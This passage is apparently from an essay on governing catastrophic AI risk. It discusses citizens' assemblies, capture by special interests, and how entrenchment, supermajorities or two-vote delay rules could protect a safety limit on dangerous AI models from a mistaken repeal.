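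The objection that the public lacks expertise is weaker for the reasons Dahl gave. However, people struggle to grasp very small probabilities, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 may feel much like one of 1 in a million. An assembly could instead compare concrete outcomes, such as expected deaths, delayed medicines and the worst case. In Mushkani's studies in Montréal, structured discussion brought residents closer together on some qualities of a street but did not resolve other disagreements. Extinction risks are much harder to judge than streets, so an assembly would need weeks of preparation and advisers from opposing sides.

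Special interests might capture the bodies that are supposed to represent the public. Choosing members by lot makes this less likely if the body is large enough. If 30% of the population supports a certain industry, its supporters have about an 8% chance of being a majority on a panel of 11, but far less than a 1-in-10,000 chance on a panel of 101. A lottery does not stop someone from bribing the members later or controlling what they read, so different organisations should run the lottery, choose the expert witnesses and pay the staff. Funding matters too, as Malanjum's cancelled travel shows. A regime that nobody can challenge can also be captured, and special interests would have fewer people to win over.

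### When a majority votes for danger

Suppose that after ten quiet years the governed grow tired of the inspectorate. They want cheaper medicines and no longer believe the warnings, so they vote to close it. A year later someone uses an AI model to make a pathogen that kills millions. The governed control a constraint only if they can repeal it, but a constraint they can repeal does not guarantee their safety. None of the five parts of the design removes this conflict.

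Many dangerous votes raise only part of the problem, because they also endanger people who had no vote. If Americans alone voted to permit the model, Indians and Brazilians would face the same pathogen. Requiring other countries to agree would not take away Americans' self-government, because the right to govern oneself does not include a right to endanger everyone else. If a majority of the whole world voted for the danger, this argument would apply only to children and future generations, who would still have had no vote.

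Even a constraint that nobody can legally repeal can fail, because rulers can ignore it, rebels can overthrow it and its guardians can misuse it. Shue asked only for a reasonable guarantee against standard threats, and a constraint that is difficult to repeal might provide one. But a foolish vote is itself a foreseeable threat, so repeal has to be difficult enough to guard against it.

The strictest method is *entrenchment*, which prevents a rule from being changed by ordinary amendment, or by any amendment. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity or democracy. Entrenchment can also protect terrible rules. In March 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, the US Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant. If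 it had taken effect, and officials had obeyed it, the later amendment that abolished slavery would have been unlawful.

The power to vote again is a better candidate for entrenchment. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because the seller would give up all future freedom. A vote that led to extinction would likewise end self-government for everyone, including people not yet born. An entrenched rule against such votes would protect the power of the governed to decide. But the rule works only for clear cases, because nearly every policy carries some small risk and someone has to decide when a risk is too great to be put to a vote. Guardians with that authority can use the rule to protect their own position, but the governed can also decide wrongly if the choice is left to them.

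*Supermajorities* leave the power with the governed but make it harder to use. In 2005, about 58% of voters in British Columbia, Canada, supported a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had recommended. The government had required 60%, so the old system stayed in place with the support of 42%.

Under a *delay* rule, a simple majority can make a change, but only by voting for it twice. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution by ordinary majorities if it passes the same text before and after a general election. The time between the votes allows a panic or the effects of a misleading campaign to fade.

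Suppose an assembly of 101 people votes on repealing the danger limit. Each member has a 45% chance of supporting repeal if it would be a mistake and a 60% chance if it is justified. Members vote independently of one another, and the second vote is independent of the first.

| Rule for repeal | Chance that a mistaken repeal passes | Chance that a justified repeal passes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote, simple majority | 16% | 98% |
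| One vote, two-thirds majority | Almost zero | 8% |
| Two votes a year apart, simple majority each time | 2% | 96% |
| No repeal allowed | Zero | Zero |

Delay looks best when errors are temporary, because it stops most mistakes and hardly any justified repeals. Supermajorities protect better against lasting errors. If a propaganda campaign raised each member's chance of supporting a mistaken repeal to 55% for both votes, the repeal would pass about 71% of the time under the delay rule and less than 1% of the time under the two-thirds rule. But supermajorities also make every mistake already in the rules harder to remove. If a simple majority can tighten the limit but only two-thirds can loosen it, each scare may add restrictions that a later simple majority cannot remove.

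A regime could combine these methods by entrenching the right to vote on its future, requiring two votes to change the danger limit in either direction, and requiring both two votes and a larger majority to close the inspectorate. Emergency halts would not need such a vote because they would expire. The night watchman's amendment rule, which requires a consensus of the major powers, is much closer to ruling out repeal.

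Delay can also do harm. If the limit is too strict, patients may die while the assembly waits for its second vote. The tribunal could reduce this harm by allowing supervised medical use in the meantime, but only within the existing limit.

Technical guarantees do not avoid the conflict. A verifier cannot prevent the people under a safety regime from later choosing a worse safety specification. Building the specification permanently into every chip would prevent that, but would also lock in any mistakes in it.

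Even with all these protections, a patient and well-informed majority could vote for something dangerous twice, by a wide margin. Ruling that out would require giving someone permanent power to overrule the governed. This would make people safer only if whoever held that power was less likely to make a fatal mistake, or turn against the people they protected, than such a majority was to form.
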